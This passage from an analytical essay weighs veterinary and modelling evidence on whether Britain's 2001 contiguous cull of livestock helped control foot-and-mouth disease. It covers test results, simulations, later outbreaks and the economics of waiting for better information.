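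Tildesley and colleagues, who favour the cull, found much the same pattern in 2009 when they compared the regional control centres. Before 26 March, nearly every centre culled an average of less than one at-risk farm (a dangerous contact or contiguous premises) for each infected farm. During the full contiguous cull, the rate rose to between three and seven in regions that had no three-kilometre cull. The Carlisle centre consistently culled the fewest at-risk farms per case, and its epidemic followed a similar course to those in Devon and south-west Scotland.

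This is evidence against the cull, but the comparison was not a controlled experiment. Carlisle also had by far the most cases, 891 against 191 at the next busiest centre. A defender of the cull could argue that the disease did most damage where officials culled fewest neighbours. Mansley would reply that more than 100 farms spread across Cumbria could have been infected before anyone confirmed a case there, so the county would have had a large epidemic anyway. Both explanations fit the numbers. The three-kilometre sheep cull was concentrated in the same area, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret.

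Mansley also compares 2001 with the epidemic of 1967–68, which vets fought with traditional methods. The two epidemic curves differ only slightly, with a higher and somewhat earlier peak in 1967. This makes it more plausible that an epidemic of this size can start to decline without a contiguous cull. But farms in 2001 were larger and more scattered, and the 1967 outbreak started on several pig farms at once, so the similarity may be partly coincidental.

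### The long tail

Nearly 400 of the 2,026 cases came between May and September, in sporadic outbreaks in areas that had previously escaped the disease. Mansley could not identify the source of many of these outbreaks. He mostly blames contaminated people, vehicles and equipment, because the outbreaks tended to occur where farms consisted of scattered parcels of land, and when farmers were cutting silage and shearing sheep.

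Both sides have trouble explaining the tail of the epidemic. Traditional control had supposedly succeeded by 22 March, and Mansley lists the tail as one of its failures. But the contiguous cull ran at full strength for most of April and did not prevent the tail either. The cull was relaxed on 26 April, at about the time farmers were turning cattle out to grass, so it is hard to tell how much the relaxation contributed. Tildesley and colleagues think some farms in the Leeds region had undetected infection until cattle went out to pasture at the end of April, and that the epidemic there then grew rapidly.

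Chis Ster and Ferguson studied the tail of the epidemic with a model that fit the cases only if cattle were about a third more infectious after 31 March. They doubted that the virus had changed, and suggested that farmers had become less careful about disinfection or were breaking the movement rules, which is similar to Mansley's explanation.

Mansley and colleagues credit the end of the epidemic to the Restricted Infected Areas that the government introduced from 27 July. Inside these areas, drivers had to disinfect every vehicle entering or leaving a farm, officials rode with the milk tankers, police patrolled, and vets blood-tested all sheep flocks. These measures seem well suited to stopping spread by vehicles and people. But the argument that they worked is that the disease died out afterwards, and Mansley and colleagues rightly reject that argument when others use it to defend the cull.

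### Infected farms that tested negative

Laboratory tests found no infection on about a quarter of the farms declared infected. Ferris, King and colleagues reviewed the samples that Pirbright had received from 1,720 of the 2,030 premises declared infected in the United Kingdom (*Comparisons of original laboratory results and retrospective analysis by real-time reverse transcriptase-PCR*, 2006). They found no trace of the virus, its genetic material or antibodies to it on 390 farms, about 23 per cent, and suggested that officials had over-reported the disease. Mansley gives 25 per cent. He adds that the samples from the last four cases were all negative, so the outbreak may have ended somewhat before its official last case on 30 September.

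Some of the 390 farms may still have had the disease. On 1,421 of the farms, Pirbright tested only for the virus and not for antibodies. Antibodies last, but the virus becomes undetectable in an animal's blisters as they heal, so a late sample could miss a genuine case. However, Ferris and colleagues used a newer method, which detects the virus's genetic material, to retest tissue that had tested negative, and the results broadly agreed with the old ones. The newer method did miss a group of related viruses from Wales, which had mutated at the point that the test recognised.

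The American Association of Swine Veterinarians, which reprinted the abstract with an editor's note, lists several reasons for vets' mistakes: inexperience with the disease, a common sheep infection called orf that causes similar sores, and mouth injuries from thistles and twigs. The movement ban made those injuries more common because it kept animals on overgrazed pasture. Vets also preferred to err on the side of caution, which was reasonable when a missed case could spread the disease through the district.

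After 27 March, however, a wrong diagnosis could also lead officials to cull the animals on neighbouring farms. Over the whole epidemic, officials culled about 1.8 contiguous farms for each infected premises. If the 390 negative farms were typical, some 700 neighbouring farms lost their animals because of them. The figure is rough because officials culled few neighbouring farms in the early weeks and some of the 390 were probably infected.

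Animals were slaughtered before laboratory results came back because doubtful cases took the longest to settle. Donaldson explains that in many cases his staff had to grow the sample in cell culture once or twice to see whether it contained virus. Faster tests existed, including one that used test strips, but the laboratory's contract with the ministry required it to use the methods prescribed by the World Organisation for Animal Health. According to the Lessons to be Learned Inquiry, before slaughter on suspicion began in late March, the diagnosis was uncertain in about 12 per cent of cases, and the wait in those cases was up to 96 hours.

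Slow test results caused only part of the delay. The Inquiry found that in the first four weeks, slaughter teams killed the animals within 24 hours of the farmer's report on only one infected farm in ten, and within 48 hours on between a quarter and a third. The teams were short of vets and equipment. A faster test would have helped with the doubtful cases, but most farms were waiting for a slaughter team.

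Under slaughter on suspicion, officials killed the animals on a suspected farm without waiting for test results, but culled those on neighbouring farms only if the suspected farm tested positive. By mid-May laboratories had tested about 90 per cent of the suspected sheep cases, and between 5 and 10 per cent were positive. If officials had culled the neighbouring animals at once, most of them would have died because of a flock that was not infected.

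### How many of the culled neighbours had the disease?

Officials never tested most contiguous farms. Lord Whitty's written answer to a July 2001 question in the House of Lords, recorded in Hansard, covers 239 of them, of which 28 had tested positive, 189 had tested negative, and 22 were awaiting results. The positives were 13 per cent of the farms with a result, fairly close to the 17 per cent of contiguous farms that King told MPs would become infected.

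The 239 farms were a small part of the total, and nothing in the answer suggests that officials chose them at random. If vets sampled the farms where they saw something suspicious, 13 per cent is too high for neighbouring farms in general. Whitty warned that the figure could also be too low, because recently infected animals may not yet have antibodies. In his table, the positive farms had an average of 141 cattle and the negative farms 66, while the negative farms had more sheep. Tildesley and colleagues later found that infected premises usually had cattle, whereas pre-emptive culling mainly affected sheep, and that officials generally gave priority to the contiguous farms at lowest risk.

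Chis Ster and Ferguson estimated how many infections testing would have missed. For each farm culled without a diagnosis, they calculated the daily chance that infected farms nearby had passed on the virus, and multiplied it by the chance that nobody would have noticed by the day of the cull. These products added up to about 97 infected farms out of 7,457, or 1.3 per cent. They estimated that 62 of the 3,103 contiguous premises in their data had been infected, or 2 per cent. Ferguson had helped to lead the Imperial team, so hostility to its work is an unlikely explanation for the low figure.

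Blood tests from the three-kilometre cull also found little infection. Mansley reports that vets sampled 115 of the culled flocks and found antibodies in two, one of which had a single weak positive among 32 samples. Mansley and colleagues later counted only one infected flock, presumably because they excluded the weak positive. Counting both flocks, the true rate could be as high as about 6 per cent because the sample was small, but the cull had supposedly targeted flocks that might be harbouring undetected infection from Longtown market.

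| Animals killed on | Evidence | Share infected |
|---|---|---|
| Farms under suspicion (sheep) | Laboratory tests by mid-May, Lessons to be Learned Inquiry | 5–10% |
| Contiguous premises | Tests on 217 farms, Hansard | 13% |
| Contiguous premises | Model estimate, Chis Ster and Ferguson | 2% |
| Dangerous contacts | Model estimate, Chis Ster and Ferguson | 1.5%, or 4.6% if vets had picked farms at triple the risk |
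| Three-kilometre cull | Blood tests on 115 flocks, Mansley | 1–2% |
| Contiguous premises | King's evidence to MPs | 17% "would become infected" |

Part of the gap between 2 and 17 per cent comes from how officials kept the records. If a farm culled as a dangerous contact or contiguous premises later tested positive, officials could reclassify it as an infected premises, as Tildesley and colleagues described in 2008. This removed the farm from the list of pre-emptive culls, which lowered the proportion of infected farms on the list. Chis Ster and Ferguson's estimate applies only to the farms that remained.

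King's figure was also a prediction about farms left alone, which could catch the virus later from somewhere else, but this explains only part of the gap. An infected farm stopped producing virus once teams had killed its animals, though some could remain on the ground and on equipment. Most of the neighbours it was going to infect directly had therefore already caught the virus and would have been incubating the disease when the cull reached them. If one neighbour in six had been infected this way, the cull should have found the virus in far more than 2 per cent.

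Chis Ster and Ferguson's figure could be too low. Their model assumed that farms culled without a diagnosis had not infected any others, and it allowed a fair amount of spread over longer distances, which reduces the estimated risk to neighbouring farms. They thought even a fivefold error was unlikely, and that fewer than 10 per cent of the contiguous farms would have been infected even then. A figure between 2 and 10 per cent seems most reasonable, which would mean that at least nine in ten of the contiguous farms on the list were free of the virus when their animals were killed.

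Ferguson and his co-author did not think this made the cull useless. They expected it to work mainly by removing healthy animals that the virus could otherwise have reached, and they compared its effect to that of vaccination. A speaker at a 2002 discussion, recorded in the Foundation for Science and Technology's *Lessons Learned from the 2001 Foot and Mouth Outbreak* (2002), similarly said it was no surprise that the animals were healthy, because the object was to kill them before the disease spread. This defence is coherent, and tests on the dead animals cannot refute it. But ministers had justified the cull on the grounds that the animals had been exposed, and the defence leaves open why vaccination would not have been enough.

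### Were sheep spreading it unseen?

One reason for killing so many sheep was the fear that flocks with faint symptoms were keeping the epidemic going. Antibodies stay in the blood after an animal recovers, so a blood test can reveal a missed infection. After the epidemic, laboratories carried out six million tests to show that Britain was free of the disease. Mansley and colleagues report that the laboratories found only a few positive animals in very few flocks, and suggest that the disease may die out by itself in sheep that graze over wide areas.

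The flocks most likely to have been infected were already dead, so the survey could have missed some of them. It also covered little except sheep, as *Risk-Targeted Selection of Agricultural Holdings for Post-Epidemic Surveillance* notes in its study of Devon, so it provides little evidence about cattle. But Chis Ster and Ferguson reached a similar conclusion without using the blood tests. In their model, cattle were the source of 88 per cent of the infections between 23 February and 31 March, and spread between sheep farms accounted for about 3 per cent. Although the vets and the modellers disagreed about a great deal, by 2007 both had concluded that sheep mattered much less once the movement ban was in place.

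### Distance and veterinary judgement

Contiguous culling was based on the assumption that the farms most at risk were those next to an infected one. Mansley had no doubt that being near an infected farm increased the risk, but he cited a 2004 study of Cumbria by Taylor, Honhold and others, who found that more than half of spread happened over distances greater than 1.5 kilometres. He concluded that measures limited to neighbouring farms were unlikely to stop the epidemic.

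That conclusion goes further than the figure allows. If each case was causing 1.6 new ones and half of those were within 1.5 kilometres, preventing all the nearby ones would leave 0.8, and the epidemic would shrink. The figure does mean that culling neighbours could prevent less than half of all spread, at best, and that vehicle disinfection and movement controls had to deal with the rest. Both the figure and the objection rely on guesses about which farm infected which. Mansley notes that an infected farm often had several possible sources, and Chis Ster and Ferguson avoided using the contact tracing because later checks had confirmed very few of the links identified early on.

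Farmers also challenged the rule in court. *Farmers Weekly*'s "Contiguous culling discord" reports that a Scottish judge, Lord Carloway, rejected Dumfriesshire farmer Peter Buckley's argument that European law allowed the government only to monitor neighbouring animals. But on 21 June, Mr Justice Harrison ruled in the High Court that the State Veterinary Service had no power to slaughter Rosemary Upton's pet sheep and pig in Somerset. Her solicitors said the ruling meant officials should assess the risk on each contiguous farm separately.

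Vets in Cumbria had by then been using their judgement in this way for some weeks. *Evaluation of the application of veterinary judgement in the pre-emptive cull* (Wingfield, Wroth and colleagues, 2004) analysed their decisions from 1 May to 30 September. The vets culled the groups of animals at risk of catching the virus directly, left no infected animals behind for long, and killed fewer animals than an automatic cull would have. The study estimated a neighbouring farm's risk of infection at 5 per cent by direct spread and 12 per cent by indirect routes. The total of 17 per cent matches King's figure, though that may be a coincidence. If the split is right, most of the risk to a neighbouring farm came from things such as boots and vehicles, which a farmer can disinfect.

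The study is the best evidence that vets could have chosen which neighbouring farms to cull, but it was written by people who had helped to run the control campaign, and it starts in May, when there were only a few cases a day. The Carlisle control centre had six vets when the outbreak began and 200 at its peak in April. In late March, vets had no time to visit every neighbouring farm and return to check on the animals. The Cumbrian results support returning to vets' judgement earlier, as more vets arrived, and perhaps trying it from the start in regions with few cases, as in Wales.

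### Later outbreaks

Britain's next outbreak, in Surrey in 2007, began with a vaccine strain that had escaped from the Pirbright site, where a private company made vaccine next to the government laboratory. Laboratory results on the evening of 3 August showed the virus in cattle on a farm near Guildford, according to the official announcement reproduced in Scoop's *Foot & Mouth Disease Confirmed In Cattle, In UK*. The Chief Veterinary Officer, Debby Reynolds, confirmed the disease, ordered a cull of the herd and banned the movement of ruminants and pigs throughout Great Britain. In 2001 the movement ban had come three days after confirmation.

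Vets still killed animals without waiting for laboratory results when they could see signs of the disease. In *Country Life's Foot and Mouth*, the Environment Secretary, Hilary Benn, says vets culled a second herd, of up to 100 cows, as a precaution while the laboratory ran overnight tests, which were positive. Officials did not bring back the automatic cull of animals on neighbouring farms, and they killed about 2,160 animals in all.

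The 2007 response had one failure. Officials removed the last of the surveillance zone on 8 September, and four days later vets found a new case near Egham, about 18 kilometres from the first farm. Officials could reimpose the restrictions, and did. Lifting them too early did serious harm, but the second outbreak was still much smaller than the 2001 epidemic, in which at least 57 farms had the virus before anyone knew.

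In January 2025 Germany's national laboratory confirmed foot-and-mouth in a small herd of water buffalo just outside Berlin, the country's first outbreak since 1988. Officials killed the herd and, as a precaution, susceptible livestock within a kilometre, so killing healthy animals near an outbreak is still part of European practice. Germany's cull did far less damage than the British one because it involved one small herd and a single ring. No other farm became infected, though this does not show whether the precautionary killing was needed. Hungary confirmed the disease on a cattle farm near the Slovak border in March, and Slovakia followed two weeks later. The two countries had eleven infected farms in total, the last in April. On some farms they were going to cull, both countries first vaccinated animals to reduce the amount of virus they gave off before slaughter teams could reach them.

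In Britain, Parliament settled the legal question in November 2002, when the Animal Health Act gave ministers the power to slaughter any animals to prevent the spread of foot-and-mouth, even if no one thinks they have been exposed. Government policy is narrower and starts with infected premises and dangerous contacts. Officials would have to justify culling beyond these during the outbreak, and emergency vaccination would be considered early as an alternative. The scientific question was still open in 2004, when the Royal Society, two years after its inquiry, was still asking for research on whether controlling an outbreak required any pre-emptive culling beyond infected premises and dangerous contacts.

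## What re-running the epidemic by simulation shows

Nobody can observe how many farms would have lost their animals in 2001 if officials had spared the farms next to infected ones. Britain had one epidemic, and the contiguous cull began in most of the country within a few days, alongside several other measures. The usual test of a forecasting model is to try it on another event of the same kind, but as Christley and colleagues note, a comparable epidemic is rarely available. Estimating how many farms the cull saved therefore requires simulating the epidemic with and without it and comparing the results.

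The fullest attempt to re-run the epidemic by simulation is the 2009 paper by Tildesley and colleagues. Two of its co-authors, Keeling and Woolhouse, had advised the government in 2001, so the group had a stake in the answer. The group still published results that reflect poorly on the policy, including evidence that officials had mostly culled the neighbouring farms least likely to catch the disease.

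### 2001 with and without the cull

The group used a refitted version of the Cambridge and Edinburgh model, which calculates transmission farm by farm in the same way as the original, with separate parameters for Cumbria, Devon, the rest of England, Wales and Scotland. Every simulated epidemic starts from the situation in February 2001. Slaughter on infected farms, the culling of dangerous contacts and the three-kilometre sheep cull happen roughly as they did in reality, and only the treatment of contiguous farms changes.

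The group tried five versions of that treatment: culling no contiguous farms, all of them, a random selection, those at lowest risk of infection, or those at highest risk. In the three selective versions, the share of contiguous farms culled matched the 2001 records, at 70 to 90 per cent depending on the region. The group counted every farm that lost its livestock, whether through infection or as a precaution, so each healthy farm culled counts against the policy.

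| Contiguous farms culled | Farms lost, with 2001 delays (range) | Length in days | Farms lost if teams met the 24/48-hour rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13,145 (9,499–16,188) | 346 | 11,894 |
| Lowest-risk | 11,405 (9,105–13,186) | 234 | 9,495 |
| Random selection | 10,413 (8,504–11,796) | 208 | 8,288 |
| Highest-risk | 9,287 (7,965–10,743) | 191 | 7,565 |
| All | 9,223 (7,525–11,040) | 195 | 7,468 |
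| What happened in 2001 | 10,598 | 220 | – |

The group judged that the real policy fell between the random and lowest-risk versions. If so, the contiguous cull saved between 1,700 and 2,700 farms, after subtracting the farms it culled. Better selection would have saved another 1,000 to 2,000 farms and shortened the epidemic by up to a month. Culling only the highest-risk neighbours worked practically as well as culling all of them.

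The range for no contiguous cull, 9,499 to 16,188, includes the real total of 10,598. The paper calls its ranges 95 per cent confidence intervals, but they are much too wide to reflect uncertainty in an average over many runs, so they presumably show how much individual simulated epidemics differ. If the totals follow a bell curve, a little under one in ten of the simulated epidemics without a contiguous cull were no larger than the real one. Someone who knew only the final total could not tell which policy Britain had followed. The length of the epidemic is slightly better evidence, because the real 220 days is just below the range without a contiguous cull, 229 to 529. But Mansley and colleagues credit the end of the epidemic to the Restricted Infected Areas, and the model has no separate term for them.

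Two assumptions probably make the epidemic without the cull look worse than it would have been. The first is that slaughter teams would have been no faster without the cull. The group used the delays recorded in 2001 for every version in the main comparison, but the teams were then also dealing with 3,619 contiguous farms. Without that work, they could have reached infected farms sooner. If they had met the 24/48-hour rule, which nobody could have expected, the loss without a contiguous cull would have been 11,894 farms, and about 1,250 of the farms counted as saved by the cull would have survived without it.

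The second concerns vets, who in the simulation name dangerous contacts at the 2001 rate even when no rule requires culling neighbouring farms. Real vets would surely have named some of those farms as dangerous contacts. Culling dangerous contacts and culling contiguous farms partly substitute for each other. In the group's simulations of Cumbria, for each infected farm, the best number of contiguous farms to cull was more than five when vets culled no dangerous contacts, and about three when they culled five.

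Counting animals instead of farms probably makes the cull, as officials carried it out, look better. The culled neighbouring farms were small, with about 330 recorded animals each, against roughly 600 on an infected farm, but a count of farms treats the two as equal losses. It also treats a healthy herd as equal to an infected one, which is harder to defend, because most infected animals would have recovered and a healthy herd had no disease to recover from.

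Probert, Jewell and colleagues (2018), in *Real-time decision-making during emergency disease outbreaks*, did count animals. Using a closely related model, they also found that culling contiguous farms did better than culling only infected farms and dangerous contacts. Vaccinating cattle around infected farms and letting them live did better than either. These results assume that teams always cleared infected farms within one day and neighbouring farms within two, which Britain rarely managed.

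### Where the cull helps

The benefit depends on where the disease starts. Tildesley and colleagues simulated outbreaks that each began in a single county, assuming that teams met the 24/48-hour rule and culled a random selection of contiguous farms.

| Outbreak starts in | Farms lost, no contiguous cull | Farms lost, contiguous cull |
|---|---|---|
| Cumbria | 9,207 | 6,018 |
| Dumfriesshire | 7,522 | 4,316 |
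| Devon | 1,029 | 469 |
| Clwyd | 889 | 351 |
| Fife | 107 | 74 |
| Gwent | 123 | 139 |
| Surrey | 30 | 32 |
| Norfolk | 28 | 29 |

In Surrey and Norfolk, livestock farms are so sparse that slaughtering the animals on infected farms and dangerous contacts ends the outbreak, and culling neighbouring farms only adds to the losses. In Cumbria and Devon, each infected farm has many others close enough to infect.

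The group then varied the transmission kernel. When they lowered its height, which sets the overall rate of spread, the best policy was to cull only infected farms and dangerous contacts. Above a critical height, the best policy switched abruptly to culling every neighbour, which saved up to about 14,000 farms. The gain shrank when the virus spread both readily and far, because many new infections then landed beyond the neighbouring farms. The setting they fitted to 2001 was in the range where culling neighbours saved farms. Choosing between the policies therefore requires a good estimate of the transmission rate in late March, which the vets dispute.

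Even where pre-emptive culling helps, clearing every farm may be excessive. Seibel, Meadows and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling target-density-based cull strategies to contain foot-and-mouth disease outbreaks*, ran the same family of model 740,000 times for four British counties. They compared emptying a whole ring around each infected farm with culling the largest farms in the ring until its density fell to a set level, between 0.05 and 0.4 farms per square kilometre. Leaving some farms alone usually meant fewer animals and fewer farms lost. In Devon, when teams could clear only a few farms a day, an average of 45 to 85 farms were lost when the whole ring was emptied, compared with 17 to 35 under partial culling. The advantage disappeared in Cumbria when they assumed that the virus travelled further. They modelled rings rather than farms that share a boundary, and closed the counties off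 from each other, so these figures are of little use for estimating the 2001 total. They do suggest that there were options in 2001 between culling all the neighbours and culling none.

### Too little or too much

The county results support the strongest argument for the cull. In Surrey, culling unnecessarily loses two extra farms, while in Devon, failing to cull loses an extra 560 on average, and total losses without the cull range up to 5,909. Tildesley and colleagues conclude that "the potential risk of under culling massively outweighs the risk of over culling". On this argument, a minister who does not know which kind of outbreak he faces should cull.

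Simulations of American outbreaks support part of this. Smith, Webb and colleagues (2025), in *Potential benefits of adaptive control strategies are outweighed by costs*, simulated about 305,000 outbreaks under each policy, starting among cattle in every county of the contiguous United States. The fixed policy began the movement ban, culling and vaccination as soon as the first farm was reported. The adaptive policy began with only the movement ban, then added culling, and added vaccination once new reports had risen by about a tenth for three days running. The choice of policy made no difference in about 97.5 per cent of outbreaks, mostly because the disease died out on or very near the first farm. In the remaining 2.5 per cent, waiting led to longer epidemics and more infected farms, with almost all of the harm in a few very bad outbreaks. Even a one-day wait did some harm.

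The asymmetry is a much weaker defence of the decision on 23 March 2001. Over-culling in Surrey takes few farms because the outbreak there never grows beyond about thirty. Britain had 514 confirmed cases on 23 March and would eventually have 2,026. In an epidemic of that size, a rule that culls nearly two neighbouring farms for each case takes thousands of farms, whether or not the cull is needed. If the epidemic was already shrinking fast, most of the 3,619 contiguous farms were culled unnecessarily, and that is more than the 1,700 to 2,700 farms that the cull saved in the simulations. The asymmetry therefore holds for a new outbreak in an unknown place, but not for a large one that may already be shrinking.

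It also fails when slaughter teams are scarce. A team sent to a healthy neighbouring farm is unavailable for an infected one, so over-culling can cause the delay it is meant to prevent. In late March 2001 Britain was short of both vets and equipment.

Fear of doing too little is not a reason to choose slaughter in particular, either. Smith and colleagues found that policies aimed at dangerous contacts did better than policies that culled or vaccinated everything within a set distance. Tildesley and colleagues accept that if officials vaccinate, culling neighbours tends to increase the number of farms lost.

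### Testing the models

In 2008 Tildesley and colleagues tested whether the model could identify the farms that caught the disease. They had fitted it only to regional totals, so the individual farms were a fair test. An average simulation from 23 February to the end of the epidemic identified 230 of the 1,958 farms that went on to report infection, or 12 per cent. Choosing farms at random would have found about 1 per cent. The model also put 92 per cent of all farms in the right category, but that figure is nearly meaningless because the great majority of British farms were never affected.

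Pairs of simulated epidemics with identical settings overlapped by only 13.5 per cent, so the model's 12 per cent accuracy was close to the limit. Chance has so much influence on which farm is infected next that even a perfect model would miss most of them. Averaging over many runs raised the share of real cases predicted to a quarter when the model named about 2,026 farms. To catch half of the real cases, it also had to name some 4,000 other farms.

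The model did worse at predicting which farms officials would cull. It got 20 to 25 per cent of them right, while pairs of simulations could agree on more than 60 per cent over a fortnight. The group attributed the gap to human judgement, because vets and officials decided case by case. This matters for simulating 2001 without the contiguous cull, because such a simulation partly forecasts what vets, farmers and slaughter teams would have done instead, and the model predicted people's decisions badly.

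Its map of neighbours is also approximate. *The performance of approximations of farm contiguity* (Flood, Porphyre and colleagues, 2013) compared the calculated boundaries with real field maps in two areas of Scotland. The method scored between 0.62 and 0.74 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The average number of neighbours per farm was about right, so the errors should affect national totals less than predictions for particular farms.

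These tests used data from the whole epidemic, which ministers did not have. Probert and colleagues refitted their model week by week, using only the infections confirmed by each date. With one week of data, the model predicted ten times the losses under vaccination that it predicted with all the data. The ranking of policies settled much sooner than the forecasts did. From 19 March, four days before ministers chose the contiguous cull, culling neighbours consistently ranked best among the options without vaccination. The forecasts improved mainly through better estimates of where undetected infections were, and much less through better estimates of how the virus spread. On 5 March the model still wrongly placed some undetected infections in the north of Scotland.

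This is the best evidence that a fast model can give sound advice even when its forecasts are bad. However, Probert and colleagues judged the early rankings against the rankings the same model produced with complete data. If the model is wrong about why cases fell, its March and December rankings can agree and both be wrong.

*Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK* did without farms, animals and culls altogether. The team fitted a growth curve with two adjustable numbers to the daily notifications:

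new cases per day = r × (total cases so far)^p

When total cases rise tenfold, daily cases also rise tenfold if p is 1, which is exponential growth, but only fourfold if p is 0.6. With 10 to 15 days of data, p could have been anything from about 0.5 to 1. With 20 to 30 days it settled near 0.6, which is clearly slower than exponential growth. The series starts on 6 February, two weeks before anyone recognised the disease, so the thirtieth day is 8 March. The data contained signs of slowing growth by that date, about a fortnight before the modellers concluded that the epidemic was out of control.

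However, this formula lets growth slow but not stop, so it cannot produce a peak. From 18 March the team used a version with a ceiling, which forecast the next ten days well but missed the long tail. Neither version can be used to compare policies. Early forecasts that do account for policy tend to be too high, for other diseases as well. *A real-time forecasting framework for emerging infectious diseases affecting animal populations* tested forecasts of Australia's 2007 outbreak of equine influenza. Those made before the peak were more uncertain or too high, and the paper advises particular caution when a model represents the effect of controls poorly.

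### Why a matching curve proves little

The University of Warwick's *Foot and Mouth Disease* page plots the modellers' predicted epidemic against the real cases. According to the caption, the model clearly captures "the action of increased controls in April". The two lines are close, but that shows only that the model can produce a curve of that shape, and a model with a quite different account of April can produce the same curve.

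Suppose, with invented numbers, that each round of infection produces 1.5 times as many cases as the last until a round reaches 250 cases, and that cases then fall by a tenth each round. In one account, cases would still multiply by 1.5 each round without the cull, and the cull alone lowers that multiplier to 0.9. In a second account, disinfection and the movement ban have already lowered it to 0.9, and the cull adds nothing. Both accounts produce the same case counts of 250, 225, 203, 182 and so on, so the counts can't show which is right. Under the first account, the next five rounds would total about 4,900 cases without the cull and about 920 with it, so the cull prevents about 4,000 cases. Under the second, the total would be about 920 either way.

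The design of the Cambridge and Edinburgh model favours the first account. Within each region, the transmission parameters stay the same from February to September, while the amount of culling changes to match the records. If farmers became more careful in March, the model cannot represent it, so the fitting has to attribute the fall in cases mostly to slaughter. The model could also understate the cull's effect. Chis Ster and Ferguson found that cattle were more infectious after 31 March, which would mean that the cull was working against a rising rate of spread.

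The fitting method also makes the timing hard to judge. The group matched running totals of the farms that reported infection, the farms culled, and the cattle and sheep on both groups of farms, because small errors in dates affect running totals less. That is sensible for estimating the size of an epidemic, but the vets' case depends on a gap of a few days between the peak in infections and the start of the cull, and running totals blur a gap that short.

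Even people who don't model culling tend to see an effect of the cull in the epidemic curve. *Forecasting* lists the contiguous cull among the likely causes of the slower growth, but the slowdown appears in data that end on 8 March, 19 days before the cull became official.

The Warwick page also contains a much larger claim, that more than three times as many farms would have been affected if officials had culled only infected premises. That scenario removes both the contiguous cull and the cull of dangerous contacts, which the vets never objected to. In the 2009 simulations, removing only the contiguous cull raised losses by about a quarter. The two figures come from different versions of the model, but they suggest that most of the benefit of killing animals ahead of the disease came from culling dangerous contacts, the traditional part of the policy.

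### Beside the veterinary findings

Mansley and colleagues found that spread was under control a week before the contiguous cull, and Tildesley and colleagues found that the cull saved farms. Both can be right because many farms were still at risk after the epidemic had peaked. More than half of the confirmed cases came after 30 March.

Whether culling neighbours helps at that stage depends on how fast cases would have fallen anyway. Between 3 and 26 April, confirmed cases dropped from about 45 a day to about 7. If a round of infection took roughly eight days, each case was causing about 0.55 new ones with the cull in place. At that rate, 100 infected farms lead to about 220 in all, and culling two neighbours for each brings the loss to about 670 farms. Without the cull, the loss would have been the same if each case had caused about 0.85 new ones. The cull therefore saved farms if the figure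 without it would have been higher than that, and otherwise added to the loss. This threshold is rough, and would move a little with a different interval between rounds or number of neighbours. Cases could have been falling without the cull whether the figure was above or below the threshold.

The simulations and the veterinary evidence conflict over Cumbria. In the simulations, culling neighbours saves about 3,200 farms when the disease starts there, compared with 560 in Devon. By Mansley's account, officials never carried out the contiguous cull in the north of the county, and cases there fell along the same curve as elsewhere, which would put the figure without the cull well below 0.85. The simulation assumes that at least 70 per cent of neighbours were culled in every region in 2001, which is hard to reconcile with Mansley or with the group's own records of light culling around Carlisle.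 But the three-kilometre sheep cull in the same district complicates Mansley's comparison. The veterinary evidence seems stronger on whether the cull was needed for cases to decline, because it comes from a place that largely went without one, but it is weaker on how many farms a better-aimed cull could have saved, which the simulations at least address.

Some of the missing evidence may still be recoverable. Officials never culled all the contiguous farms, so the records include neighbours that kept their animals. Comparing all the spared farms with all the culled ones would mislead, because officials tended to spare cattle, which were at higher risk. Farms on either side of a boundary between two control centres would make a fairer comparison, since they were much alike but faced different amounts of culling. Modellers could also fit their parameters to data from outside Cumbria, then try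 to predict Cumbria's epidemic from the culling that took place there. The 2009 version does not test this, because the group gave Cumbria its own parameters. Comparing the genomes of stored virus samples could show how often the disease passed between neighbouring farms.

Officials could answer this question more easily in a future outbreak. In 2001 the slaughter teams could not reach every neighbouring farm within 48 hours, so some farms had to wait. If officials had chosen those farms by lot and recorded what happened to them, they would have learned what the cull was preventing.

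## When waiting for confirmation pays

On 23 March 2001, ministers could either start killing healthy herds based on a forecast or wait some days for better evidence while the virus spread. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, mostly with examples about wild land and factories. Their work gives a fairly simple rule for when to act without confirmation, and epidemiologists have done related calculations for foot-and-mouth.

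### Keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, were responding to pollution studies that treated uncertain damage as certain. They considered land that could be developed now or later. Development is irreversible, but land left alone can still be developed later. They showed that an analyst who ignores the chance of learning more will be too quick to favour development. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

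Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument in two periods. As an invented example, suppose developed land will be worth 60 next year, while wild land will be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal chances. Developing now also brings in 10 this year.

An analyst who replaces the uncertain value with its average values wild land at 50 next year. Developed land would be worth 60, so he would develop next year anyway. He therefore develops now and collects the extra 10, for a total of 70. But an analyst who expects to learn the true value before next year's decision would keep the land wild if it is worth 100 and develop it otherwise. She waits, because that plan is worth 80 on average.

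The difference between the 80 and the 60 that waiting seemed to be worth is the *quasi-option value*. In general, it is the average value of making the best choice for each outcome, minus the value of the single choice that is best on average. It can't be negative, because someone who learns nothing useful can still do what they would have done anyway. The OECD points out that it depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn occurring together.

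Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar idea for business investment. Fisher illustrates it with a factory that makes one widget a year for ever. Suppose the factory costs 1,000 and widgets sell for 100 this year. From next year the price will be either 150 or 50, with equal chances, and will stay there. At 10 per cent interest the expected income is worth 1,100 today, so building now makes an expected profit of 100. If the firm instead waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, its expected profit is worth about 295 today.

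McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that under reasonable assumptions a firm should wait to invest in an irreversible project until its benefits are twice its cost.

Fisher argues that the two kinds of option value are formally the same. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, more carefully separates the value of learning if one preserves the land from the net value of preserving it. This distinction matters little for the cull. The assumption that information arrives whether or not anyone acts, which Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call "independent learning", matters more. But an irreversible action can destroy information. Once a healthy flock is dead, nobody can find out whether it would have caught the disease.

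### When learning does not favour caution

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved that if an all-or-nothing choice is irreversible and holding back is right for someone who expects to learn a little, it is also right for someone who expects to learn more. He also showed that a planner deciding how much farmland to pave over for roads should pave less now when expecting better information.

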